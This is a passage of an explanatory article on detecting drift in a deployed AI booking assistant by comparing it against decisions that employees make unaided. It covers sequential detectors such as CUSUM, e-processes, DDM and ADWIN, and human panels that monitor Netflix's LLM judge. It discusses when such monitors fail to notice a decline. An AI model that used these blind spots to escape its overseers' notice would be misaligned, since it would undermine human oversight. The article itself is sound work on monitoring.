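Assuming that human slips are independent of model errors is a more serious problem. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) adds a term for the covariance between a model's accuracy and the unreliability of the labels, and notes that the two will generally be related. Keswani and colleagues' results suggest this is because people also struggle with hard cases. Suppose staff slip on 28% of unfamiliar decisions and 8% of familiar ones, for an average of 10% when one decision in ten is unfamiliar. Opening the foreign office raises the unfamiliar share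 to 40%, which raises the slip rate to 16% and also increases the model error. Disagreement then climbs from 13.6% to 20.5%. Anyone who still assumed a 10% slip rate would estimate the model error at 13%, when it is 8%. Reporting the two types of decision separately helps, because the disagreement rate within each has not changed (about 34% for unfamiliar decisions and 11% for familiar ones).

Comparing human decisions with the assistant's doesn't reveal errors that both make. If a misleading hotel listing fools both in an extra 3% of cases, model error rises by three percentage points but the disagreement rate doesn't rise.

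### Choices and written instructions

An experiment by Ellis and Huang suggests that even if most disagreements are slips, checking the assistant against employees' written instructions would be no more reliable than checking it against their decisions. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices on 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, the copy with the instructions 71%, and a copy that knew nothing about the person 65%.

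The difficulty seems to lie in putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. The advantage of choices over people's instructions was largest for people who often departed from the standard economic theory of choice under risk, for instance by preferring a sure prize to a gamble but switching to the gamble when both became less likely. These people were harder to predict from either their choices or their instructions.

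The average advantage of three points is modest, and results varied between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Of the participants for whom the choice of agent made a difference, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. The experiment also covered only lotteries, where a few numbers describe each option completely. In other tasks, a single instruction such as "never book a hotel without step-free access" may clarify a requirement that would still be unclear after dozens of bookings. Written instructions can therefore supplement withheld decisions, particularly for firm requirements, but an employee's confidence in them is poor evidence that they are accurate.

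### What people want and what they know

Only the employee can say whether a quiet room matters more than a short walk to the conference. Whether the room is quiet is a question of fact, and the assistant may know the answer when the employee doesn't.

Suppose the assistant has read last week's reviews of a hotel, which mention drilling from seven in the morning. The employee, who values quiet, picks that hotel from the list, and the assistant avoids it. The log records a disagreement, although the assistant's choice fits the employee's preference better than the employee's own. Paying more attention would not have helped the employee, because the drilling wasn't mentioned in the list.

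A gain in the assistant's knowledge can therefore look like drift. Before the assistant had access to recent reviews, it might have chosen the noisy hotel too, and the two choices would have matched. If employees now choose wrongly in a further 4% of cases because they lack such facts, the effect in the formula is the same as raising the slip rate from 10% to 14%. Disagreement rises from 14% to 17.6%, even though the model of their preferences hasn't changed.

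The employee may also know more than the assistant, as the traveller with a late meeting did. Retraining the assistant on the employee's preferences won't prevent the next mistake of this kind, because the assistant needs the missing calendar entry.

People regard some of their own choices as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit it. This supports treating a first answer as evidence of what someone wants, open to correction. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that some people break such principles on purpose and consider it rational. It also notes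 that such experiments involve some teaching or "preaching", so a revised answer may partly reflect what participants were taught. An organisation should therefore be slow to overrule an employee's choice as a mistake, because a manager who calls the riverside hotel a bad choice may only be expressing their own taste.

### Better answers and what they cost

Giving the employee and the assistant the same facts removes many disagreements that have nothing to do with preferences. The software could show the employee the recent reviews of all 60 hotels along with the prices, but that would make a long page. If the assistant summarizes the reviews instead, it can again influence the choice, because a note about drilling at one hotel is close to a recommendation against it. A compromise is to record the unaided decision first, then show the employee the facts the assistant had and let them choose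 again before the booking goes through. If they change their choice, that suggests the disagreement came from missing information. Only the first choice counts as unaided, and the employee has to decide twice.

More time should reduce slips due to haste. If an extra two minutes per case cut the slip rate from 10% to 5%, the baseline disagreement rate would fall from 14% to 9.5%, and a rise in model error to 15% would increase disagreement by nine points instead of eight. This would take an extra 200 minutes of staff time a day across the 100 withheld decisions. The benefit is uncertain, because time spent is a poor guide to care. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with one another, while going back and forth between two responses was more common among those who disagreed. In the kidney study, slower participants were slightly less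 consistent. People probably spend longer on cases they find hard, so neither result shows that extra time makes a decision worse. However, a compulsory delay will not give people a firm preference if they don't have one.

The organisation can also measure the slip rate by showing employees some old cases again in a new order. If 18% of their answers to two-option questions change, the slip rate is about 10%. But the second answer is hypothetical, because the employee has already made the booking and may have stayed in the hotel by then.

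Many disagreements hardly matter, because people reverse themselves most often when they value two options almost equally, and then they lose little whichever one they get. The organisation could therefore weight each disagreement by its importance, such as the money a wrong choice would lose or how strongly the employee says they prefer their option. But a few large cases can then dominate the measure and make it swing by chance from day to day. If 12 of a day's 14 disagreements involve $5 each and two involve $200 each, those two account for $400 of the $460 total. Someone also has to set the weights before comparing the choices. Dropping weak preferences is simpler but discards a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only clear preferences for its main test, which left 291 pairs out of 821 judgments.

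### Several people per case

Another remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this to monitor an AI judge that checks the short explanations attached to its recommendations, such as a line saying that a film resembles one the viewer has seen. The judge assesses hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Netflix samples about 300 of these weekly, taking fixed proportions from those the judge passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and giving extra weight to new titles. At least three trained people rate each one, and Netflix treats the majority verdict as correct.

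Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against the majority. An alert goes out if the judge's score is more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. For example, if three raters scored 94%, 91% and 88%, the average would be 91% and the standard deviation 3 points, so a judge's score below 85% would trigger an alert. The same test applies separately to new titles, where Netflix expects problems to appear first.

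The limit falls when the raters disagree more, so that the judge is not penalised in a week when the cases are hard for everyone, but a real decline can then go unnoticed. With rater scores of 92%, 84% and 76%, the limit would drop to 68%. The limit also cannot show whether the raters themselves are getting worse. However, the comparison slightly favours the raters over the judge, because each rater's vote counts towards the majority. If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time on pass-or-fail questions, each agrees with the majority 91% of the time, while a judge that is wrong equally often agrees with it about 88% of the time.

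During a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers, the judge never fell below the limit, so the alarm has not yet been tested on a real decline. But the human reviewers found problems that did not show up in the scores. Some explanations met every formal requirement and still read oddly, and comparisons between stand-up comedy specials relied on surface labels and ignored very different cultural settings. When such problems recur, Netflix rewrites the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow.

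If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority decision is wrong in only 2.8% of cases, but it takes three times the human effort. Netflix's raters, like the exam scorers in Texas, apply a shared written standard, but there is none for choosing a hotel in Lisbon. Panels are better suited to the replies that staff send on the organisation's behalf than to hotel choices, because the organisation can write down what a good answer to a complaint should contain.

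## The statistics that turn disagreement into an alarm

In the running example, staff disagree with the assistant on average on 14 of each day's 100 withheld decisions. Chance alone moves that count between about 7 and 21, so one day with 19 disagreements is little evidence of drift. If model error tripled to 15%, the average would rise to 22, but nearly half of all days would still fall within that range.

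A detector is a rule for deciding when the counts have been too high for too long. False-alarm control is a guaranteed limit on how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Detection delay is the number of decisions, or the time, between a change and the alarm. Making the detector more sensitive shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

### Testing every day

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a day's count of disagreements reaches a fixed limit. If the limit is 21, chance alone will trigger the alarm on 3.6% of days while the disagreement rate stays at 14%. Most researchers would accept that risk in a single experiment, but the organisation checks every day, and each check can raise a false alarm. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, give the chance of no false alarms in w independent checks as (1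 − α)^w, where α is the chance of one at each check. With α at 3.6%, the organisation has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm in its first 20 working days, and should expect about nine in a year of 250. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, similarly warns that daily checks at the usual 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year.

The formula assumes that each test uses new data. A manager who tests the last five days every morning reuses four-fifths of the data each time, which makes the overall risk harder to calculate but does not remove it. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) simulated yes-or-no data with a constant rate and computed an ordinary confidence bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong at that rate when it was checked once, at a sample size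 fixed in advance. When it was recomputed as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon climbed well above 10%.

One correction is to cap the total chance of ever raising a false alarm and divide it among all future looks. If the organisation sets the cap at 5% and gives look number i a share proportional to 1/i², the thirtieth look gets 0.0034%. The limit on day 30 would then be 30 disagreements, and even if the disagreement rate rose to 22%, the count would reach that limit on only about one day in 25.

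A daily limit also leaves out evidence from earlier days. If there are 19 disagreements a day for five days, the total is 95, when 70 would be normal. That is more than three standard deviations above normal, but no single day reaches the limit of 21.

### A running tally of evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one day to the next. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. Here it compares two explanations of the record: that disagreement is still 14%, and that it has risen to 22%. A disagreement is 0.22 / 0.14 = 1.571 times as likely on the second explanation as on the first. An agreement is 0.78 / 0.86 = 0.907 times as likely. After every withheld decision, the software updates a tally:

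new tally = max(old tally, 1) × 1.571 after a disagreement, or × 0.907 after an agreement

If the tally has fallen below 1, it restarts from 1 at the next decision. Months of agreement therefore cannot push the tally so low that a later change takes longer to detect. The alarm goes off when the tally reaches a threshold, here 1,000.

A day with 22 disagreements multiplies the tally by about 10, so three such days take it from 1 to just over 1,000. A day with 19, too few to trigger the daily limit, roughly doubles the tally, and consecutive days like this would set off the alarm on the eleventh day. An ordinary day with 14 lowers the tally towards 1.

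Logarithms give the average delay, because they turn multiplication into addition. If disagreement really is 22%, the logarithm of the tally grows on average by

0.22 × ln 1.571 + 0.78 × ln 0.907 = 0.0233

per withheld decision. It has to reach ln 1,000 = 6.91, which takes about 6.91 / 0.0233 = 297 withheld decisions. With 5% of decisions withheld, that is some 5,900 decisions in all: three days for the whole organisation, or about 148 working days for one person who makes two withheld decisions a day. The figure is an average with a standard deviation of about 170, so an alarm after one day or after five would not be unusual.

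*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) explains why no other rule could do much better. The growth rate of 0.0233 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates, which measures how easy they are to tell apart using data. If a detector's false alarms are γ observations apart on average, and γ is large, its delay is at least about ln γ divided by this divergence. CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay, but only if the user has specified both rates correctly.

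The delay depends heavily on the size of the change and on the rate that the detector bets on.

| Actual disagreement | Rate bet on | Rate regarded as normal | Withheld decisions to reach 1,000 | Whole organisation | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 14% | 34 | Under a day | 17 days |
| 40% | 22% | 14% | 57 | Under a day | 28 days |
| 22% | 22% | 14% | 297 | 3 days | 148 days |
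| 22% | 22% | 16% | 564 | 6 days | 282 days |
| 16.4% | 16.4% | 14% | About 3,000 | 30 days | About 6 years |
| 16.4% | 22% | 14% | No steady growth | – | – |

The last two rows are bad news for the organisation, because disagreement will be 16.4% after the foreign office opens if the slip rate stays at 10%. Even a detector tuned to exactly this rate would take 30 working days, no faster than waiting six weeks for the first complaint. A detector tuned to 22% would take longer, because its tally tends to grow only when disagreement exceeds 17.8%. Below that rate, it would signal only after a chance run of disagreements.

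Pooling everyone's decisions speeds up the detection of changes that affect everyone, but can hide a change in one person. If the new parent's disagreement rate jumps from 14% to 40%, the organisation's overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. A separate detector for that employee would take about 17 working days to detect the change, and running one for each of the fifty employees would produce fifty times as many false alarms as running a single one.

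The Page-Hinkley test is related to CUSUM but doesn't require the user to specify a suspected new rate. It adds up each result's difference from the average so far, minus a small allowance, and signals when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. With an average of 14% and an allowance of 4 points, a disagreement adds 0.82 and an agreement subtracts 0.18. The total falls by 4 per 100 decisions at 14% disagreement and rises by 4 per 100 at 22%. The user has to choose the allowance and the trigger level, and the test has no general formula linking them to a false-alarm rate.

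### What a threshold guarantees

The threshold of 1,000 is easier to interpret if we think of the tally as the money of a gambler who bets, on every withheld decision, that disagreement has risen. If the rate is still 14%, each unit staked returns 0.14 × 1.571 + 0.86 × 0.907 = 1 on average, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the gambler can't expect to profit, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

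Statisticians call a record of this kind an e-process. It never goes below zero and, if nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever someone chooses to check it. The organisation can therefore check it every minute without raising the false-alarm rate. If nothing has changed, an e-process that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000.

For drift, a single e-process has a serious weakness. Its value shrinks while the model works well, and after ten ordinary days it would typically be about a billionth. If disagreement then rose to 22%, the alarm would need nearly 1,200 withheld decisions instead of 297. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore start a new e-process at every observation and combine them. Taking the largest gives CUSUM. Adding them all up gives the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure:

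new sum = (old sum + 1) × 1.571 after a disagreement, or × 0.907 after an agreement

| Withheld decision | Single e-process | CUSUM | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Disagreement | 1.43 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| Disagreement | 2.24 | 2.47 | 6.28 |
| Agreement | 2.03 | 2.24 | 6.60 |
| Disagreement | 3.19 | 3.52 | 11.95 |

Every decision adds one new unit to the sum, and fair bets don't change the expected value of the units already there. After n decisions without drift, the expected sum is therefore at most n. Shin and colleagues use this to prove that the sum takes at least 1,000 observations, on average, to reach 1,000 by chance. CUSUM is never larger than the sum, so the same guarantee applies to CUSUM.

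The organisation collects 1,000 withheld decisions in only ten working days, while one person takes 500 working days, or two working years. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that one false alarm per 100 observations may be far too many if each one leads to costly retraining, and that one per 5,000 may be necessary before people trust the alarms. If the organisation wants at least a working year between false alarms, it needs a threshold of 25,000. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 25,000 increases the estimated delay only from 297 withheld decisions to about 435, because each tenfold increase adds about 99 decisions.

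The guarantee is a minimum. The sum's average stays fairly close to it, but a standard approximation puts CUSUM's average at about 50,000 withheld decisions before a false alarm for a threshold of 1,000, which is two years for the organisation rather than ten days. An organisation with a long, stable record could use simulation to find a lower CUSUM threshold that still gives the false-alarm rate it wants. Without such a record, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum, which signals at least as soon as CUSUM at the same threshold.

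Organisations that prefer to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can give the successive e-processes starting weights that add up to 1. Farran uses 1/(t(t + 1)) for the e-process that starts at observation t. Later changes then take longer to detect. An e-process that starts after 100 working days, at about the 10,000th withheld decision, has a weight of one in 100 million, and needs about 790 extra decisions to make up for it.

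The organisation could also average several e-detectors, since the result is still a valid e-detector. For example, it could give equal weight to detectors designed for rates of 16%, 18%, 22% and 40%. If the rate rose to 22%, the average would be at least a quarter of the value of the 22% detector alone, so raising an alarm would take at most about 60 more withheld decisions. The combined detector would also respond to smaller changes.

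All this assumes that when nothing is wrong, the chance of disagreement on the next decision is at most 14%, whatever has happened so far. The chance may vary below that level, and the decisions don't otherwise need to be independent. But if people are careless every Monday morning and the rate is then 18%, the bets favour the gambler on those mornings and the guarantee fails. When withholding rates are unequal, disagreements are weighted rather than recorded as yes or no, so they need a different bet. Shin and colleagues' framework covers any measure with known upper and lower limits.

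### DDM, ADWIN and moving averages

Researchers on concept drift developed several detectors to monitor the errors of a classifier that keeps learning. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, tracks the error rate p since monitoring began and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i), where i is the number of observations. It also records their lowest values. According to the scikit-multiflow documentation page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, the method issues a warning when p + s reaches the minimum error rate plus two minimum standard deviations, and signals drift at three.

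DDM assumes that errors stay level or fall while the world is stable, and its limits do not account for repeated checks. It also detects drift more slowly as the record grows, because old results dilute new ones in the overall average. If the organisation has 1,000 withheld decisions on record at 14% disagreement and the rate jumps to 22%, the average takes about 400 more decisions to cross the drift limit, ignoring chance variation. With 10,000 decisions on record, it takes about 960.

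Slow changes are harder for DDM to detect because the average rises gradually. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a variant for such cases, *Early Drift Detection Methodology* (EDDM), which tracks the number of observations between consecutive errors.

A moving average that gives recent results more weight forgets old ones faster. The exponentially weighted version updates itself as

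new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λ × latest result

and signals when it rises a set number of standard deviations above the baseline. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of such methods, mentions a suggested λ of 0.2. For withheld decisions, that is far too jumpy. With a baseline of 14% and a limit of three standard deviations, the alarm level is 49%. Three disagreements in a row move the average from 14% to 31%, 45% and then 56%, and such a run occurs by chance about every four days. With λ at 0.01, the limit is about 21%, and the average takes some 260 decisions to cross it after a rise to 22%. The multiple of three is only a convention. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) presents a version that lets the user control the rate of false alarms.

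ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length by comparing the older and newer parts. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced the method. If the last 300 withheld decisions show 22% disagreement and the 1,000 before them show 14%, ADWIN tests whether chance could explain a gap that large for samples of those sizes. If not, it drops the older part. It needs neither a known baseline nor a suspected new rate. ADWIN limits the chance of wrongly shortening the window at any one step, but Farran points out that this does not limit the chance over a whole stream, because the number of steps keeps growing.

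Farran compared these methods on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. A neural network predicted a number, and the detectors monitored its errors. PITMonitor, Farran's own e-process method, checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match what happens.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm before the change | Average delay, sudden change | Average delay, gradual change | Average delay, change spreading in three steps |
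|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | Too few valid detections | Too few valid detections | Too few valid detections |

ADWIN did best by a wide margin, even though it has no guarantee for the whole stream. But Farran ran every established method with its library's default settings, so the Page-Hinkley result mostly shows that the defaults did not suit these data. DDM also received only whether each error was larger than a typical one, while ADWIN received the size of the error. Withheld decisions usually give the same kind of yes-or-no signal that DDM received, so an organisation should not expect delays as short as ADWIN's.

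### Uncertain baselines and slow drift

The calculations so far treat the 14% baseline as known. In practice the organisation has to estimate it, and a small underestimate can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true rate is 16% but the organisation estimates 14% from the first five days of withheld decisions (500 decisions), the average time between CUSUM's false alarms falls from about 50,000 withheld decisions to about 4,000, or from two years to two months. An estimate from 500 decisions would be at least two points too low about one time in ten.

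In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) show the same problem in simulated measurements. They set CUSUM's threshold so that false alarms would average 100 observations apart if the baseline were known. When they estimated the baseline from past data, the actual average varied widely between samples, even with 1,000 past observations. To correct for this, they resample the past data many times to estimate how far off the baseline tends to be, then adjust the threshold accordingly. In their example, this gives a 90% chance that false alarms average at least 100 observations apart, though real changes take somewhat longer to detect.

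Another method, from *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012), needs no baseline. It considers every point at which a yes-or-no record could have changed and uses Fisher's exact test to compare the results before and after that point. Given the total number of disagreements, the test calculates the probability that chance would put so few of them in the earlier part. This probability does not depend on the underlying disagreement rate. The method raises an alarm if the split with the strongest evidence of a change crosses a limit, and that split also gives an estimate of when the change happened.

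The limits come from simulating a million streams at a rate of 50%, where false alarms are most common. A version designed to average 500 observations between false alarms averaged 529 to 589 at a rate of 10%, and roughly 1,000 at 1%. The method performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given both rates. But it needs some results from before the change, so if the assistant was already a poor match on the first day of monitoring, there is no earlier period to compare with.

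Gradual drift is a problem for both kinds of detector. Suppose disagreement climbs steadily from 14% to 22% over 100 working days. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline and a bet on 22% starts to rise steadily only around day 47, when the rate passes 17.8%, and typically reaches 1,000 around day 65. A detector that keeps re-estimating its baseline may do worse, because each week's slightly higher rate raises the baseline. The organisation can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed baseline from a period when it had other evidence that the assistant was working well.

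### Alarms for harmful changes only

With enough data, a good detector will pick up a rise from 14% to 14.5%, which nobody would want to act on. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should mean that a model's performance has become worse by more than a margin the user chose in advance. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the data have to overturn, is

current error rate ≤ original error rate + tolerance

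The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the original rate from a fixed sample, and a lower bound on the current rate that remains valid however often someone checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The chance that it ever goes off without a harmful change is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates, such as 2.5% + 2.5%. The upper bound also allows for error in estimating the original rate. This allowance was about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 observations in one simulation.

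In another experiment, they trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, set the alarm's tolerance to 10 percentage points, and then fed the network distorted images. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently raise the alarm. Moving the digits sideways did, although this is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a human eye. A detector that looked for any change in the images could have raised the alarm for all three.

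The organisation can add a tolerance to its own detector by replacing the 14% baseline with 16%, which corresponds to a model error of 7.5%. The multipliers become 1.375 and 0.929, and the average delay in detecting a rise to 22% increases from 297 to 564 withheld decisions. The foreign office's 16.4% would be so close to the tolerated rate that detecting it would take more than 100,000 withheld decisions. By adding a tolerance, the organisation therefore chooses to ignore problems up to a certain size, and in practice it will also ignore somewhat larger ones.

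*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) shows how much this decision can matter with real data. Xu monitored models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early, including one left unchanged after 2015. For that model, a rule that looked for any change in how strongly early repayments followed the model's scores raised an alarm in April 2018. A test of whether that relationship had fallen below an acceptable minimum raised none between 2016 and 2025. Both rules used monthly data and a threshold of 20, which guarantees an average of at least 20 months between false alarms for the first rule and at most a 5% chance of ever raising one for the second.

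Podkopaev and Ramdas also cover an error rate that keeps changing, by monitoring its average since the start. After a long good record, a recent change can take a long time to show in this average. If disagreement is 14% for 10,000 withheld decisions and then jumps to 22%, the average does not pass 16% until some 3,300 decisions later, or 33 working days, and statistical uncertainty adds to that delay. The average may also stay high after a problem has gone, because it still includes the old bad spell. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a new test can begin at every observation, as in an e-detector, but the guarantee then concerns the average time between false alarms.

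### Detectors that need no human answers

Every method so far needs unaided decisions. Label-free detectors look only at what goes into a model, or at what the model does with it. (A label is the correct answer to a case, here the person's choice.)

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's training data, an older reference sample and the new data into batches. It measures how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a new batch, then tests whether the two sets of distances differ. An organisation could apply this to the assistant's requests. When the foreign office opens, unfamiliar decisions rise from about 200 a day to about 800. Even a simple count would reveal this change on the first day, while the disagreement rate takes 30 days to show it. But the count shows only that the work has changed, and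 the assistant might have handled the new cases well.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones by training a second model to predict where the first goes wrong. The method uses old cases with known answers to set a cut-off for flagging likely errors, then monitors the share of new cases above it. The second model does not have to be very accurate, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones. Across a large set of artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On American census data from different states and years, it detected 48%, with 2% of alarms false. These figures depend on the paper's own statistical criteria for a harmful change.

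The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that cases the second model wrongly flags do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests. But it does not cover errors that the second model fails to flag, and a change in preferences can cause such errors.

When the employee becomes a parent, the requests, the flights, the prices and the assistant's bookings all stay the same, so a label-free detector is no more likely to raise an alarm. Tan and colleagues state formally that a detector without labels can find a change in the inputs, whether or not the right answers also change, but cannot find a change in the right answers alone. More data or a better model of past errors would not help, because both describe what the employee used to want. Predictions can reduce the number of human answers needed, but someone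 still has to ask the employee to choose a flight.

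## How many decisions to withhold, and which

Each withheld decision takes up an employee's time, but if the organisation withholds fewer, the assistant makes more wrong choices before the alarm goes off. The running example assumes a rate of 5%, and the organisation can find a better-founded rate by weighing employees' time against those wrong choices. It can also save effort by choosing when to ask people and which decisions to give them.

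### A square-root rule

The following rule is a rough calculation for the running example, not a published result. Let k be the cost of one human decision and p the chance, at each decision, that drift begins. Let m be the average loss per delegated decision while nobody has noticed the drift, and N the number of withheld decisions that the detector needs. At a withholding rate of b, collecting N withheld decisions takes N/b decisions in all, so the average cost per decision is

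cost = bk + pmN/b

The first term is staff time, and the second is the expected loss between a change and the alarm. A higher b raises the first and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

best b = √(pmN/k)

If cost is measured in human decisions, k = 1. Suppose drift begins once every 20,000 decisions on average, or every ten working days. If drift triples the model's error rate from 5% to 15%, it adds one error in every ten decisions. If each error costs as much as five human decisions, m is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. CUSUM needs 297 withheld decisions to detect this change, so the best withholding rate is √(0.5 × 297 / 20,000), or about 8.6%.

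| Withholding rate | Human decisions a day | Average delay (working days) | Daily loss from unnoticed drift | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50 | 5.9 | 594 | 644 |
| 5% | 100 | 3.0 | 297 | 397 |
| 8.6% | 172 | 1.7 | 172 | 345 |
| 15% | 300 | 1.0 | 99 | 399 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.7 | 74 | 474 |

The total cost at the assumed rate of 5% is only 15% higher than at the best rate, so the organisation doesn't need precise figures for p and m. Withholding too few decisions is more expensive than withholding too many. A rate five percentage points below the best raises the total cost by 40%, while a rate five points above raises it by 11%.

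The best rate changes slowly with p because of the square root. If drift began once in a working year instead of every ten days, p would be 25 times smaller, but the best rate would fall only by a factor of five, to 1.7%. Staff would then make 34 withheld decisions a day, and the alarm would take about nine working days to detect drift. False alarms hardly affect the result. If each one wastes as much time as 500 human decisions and there is one per 50,000 withheld decisions, they add 1% to k.

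Small changes call for a higher rate than large ones, because N grows faster than m shrinks. When the foreign office opens, model error rises by only three percentage points, so m is 0.15, but N is about 3,000, and the rule gives a rate of 15%. Even at that rate, the alarm would take 20,000 decisions, by which time the next change would probably have begun. The formula is unreliable here because it ignores such overlaps. An organisation may reasonably decide not to look for drift this small with a detector that covers all decisions at once.

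### Holdout sets for medical risk scores

Medical statisticians have studied a similar trade-off. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment makes high-risk patients look healthier in the records. A new score fitted to those records would underestimate their risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout set, a random group of patients who get no score. Doctors treat them according to ordinary good practice, and statisticians fit the next score to their outcomes.

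If T is the total number of patients and n the number in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(T − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score came from n holdout patients. A larger holdout set leaves more people without a score but makes the next score more accurate for everyone else. If the score's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows with the square root of T. Four times as many patients need a holdout set only twice as large.

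The rule for withheld decisions follows the same pattern. If the organisation doubled to 100 staff and changes still came as often in calendar time, the chance of drift per decision would halve. The best withholding rate would fall from 8.6% to 6.1%, but the number of withheld decisions would rise from 172 to 244 a day. Large organisations can therefore monitor shared drift with less effort per person.

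Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies in all. They had no access to the original patient data, so they estimated the score's accuracy on synthetic data. With one estimation method, the best holdout set was 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia over five years. A more flexible method gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. As in the table above, quite different sizes gave almost the same result. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise erring on the large side.

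A holdout set is used to train the next model on a fixed schedule, and it doesn't signal drift. The people in it bear a medical risk for everyone else's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this can still be more ethical, because without a holdout set the errors in an outdated or badly refitted score affect the whole population. In an office, the burden is mostly time, and a random draw that gives everyone an equal chance of selection spreads it evenly.

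### How short the delay could be

A constant withholding rate spreads human answers evenly over time, although they are most useful just after a change. In the running example, collecting the 297 answers takes about 5,900 decisions. An organisation that collected a human answer for every decision from the moment of the change would need only 297 decisions.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies how close a monitor can get to this if it decides when to ask for labels using only the labels it already has. The result is a lower bound on the detection delay:

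delay ≥ ln A / h(r) + 1/b, to first order

Here A is the alarm threshold, r is the error rate after the change, and h(r) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between r and the highest acceptable rate. In the running example, r is the disagreement rate and the highest acceptable rate is 14%. The first term is the 297 decisions from the CUSUM calculation, and the second is the wait for the first answer after the change, 1/0.05 = 20 decisions. The sum is 317 decisions, compared with about 5,900 at a constant random rate.

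The gap is so large because b limits the requests only while the model works well. After a harmful change, people may answer every case. One of Cao's sampling rules requests every label while a running score stays above zero and then pauses for a fixed number of cases. When the model works well, the score soon drops below zero, so the rule is paused most of the time. After a harmful change, the score tends to climb and the requests continue. In the ideal case, staff would still give about 297 answers after the change, but within 317 decisions. Under the assumptions of the cost rule, raising the alarm 5,600 decisions sooner would avoid errors worth 2,800 human decisions.

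Cao proves the bound for sudden changes, with independent cases before and after, and measures the delay for a change at the worst possible moment. The proof also requires that the chance of a false alarm within the first n decisions be at most n/A, at least over an initial period. A guarantee on the average time to a false alarm isn't enough, as an impractical counterexample shows. Suppose a monitor makes one random choice at the start. With 95% probability, it raises an alarm at once and requests no answers. Otherwise, it requests every answer and uses a threshold of 20,000. On average, it requests 5% of answers and takes more than 1,000 decisions to raise a false alarm, yet it avoids the wait of 1/b.

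The figure of 317 shows the scale of the two main terms, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum, because a more exact bound subtracts (3/h(r)) × ln ln A and a constant. At a threshold of 1,000, the first correction alone is about 250 decisions.

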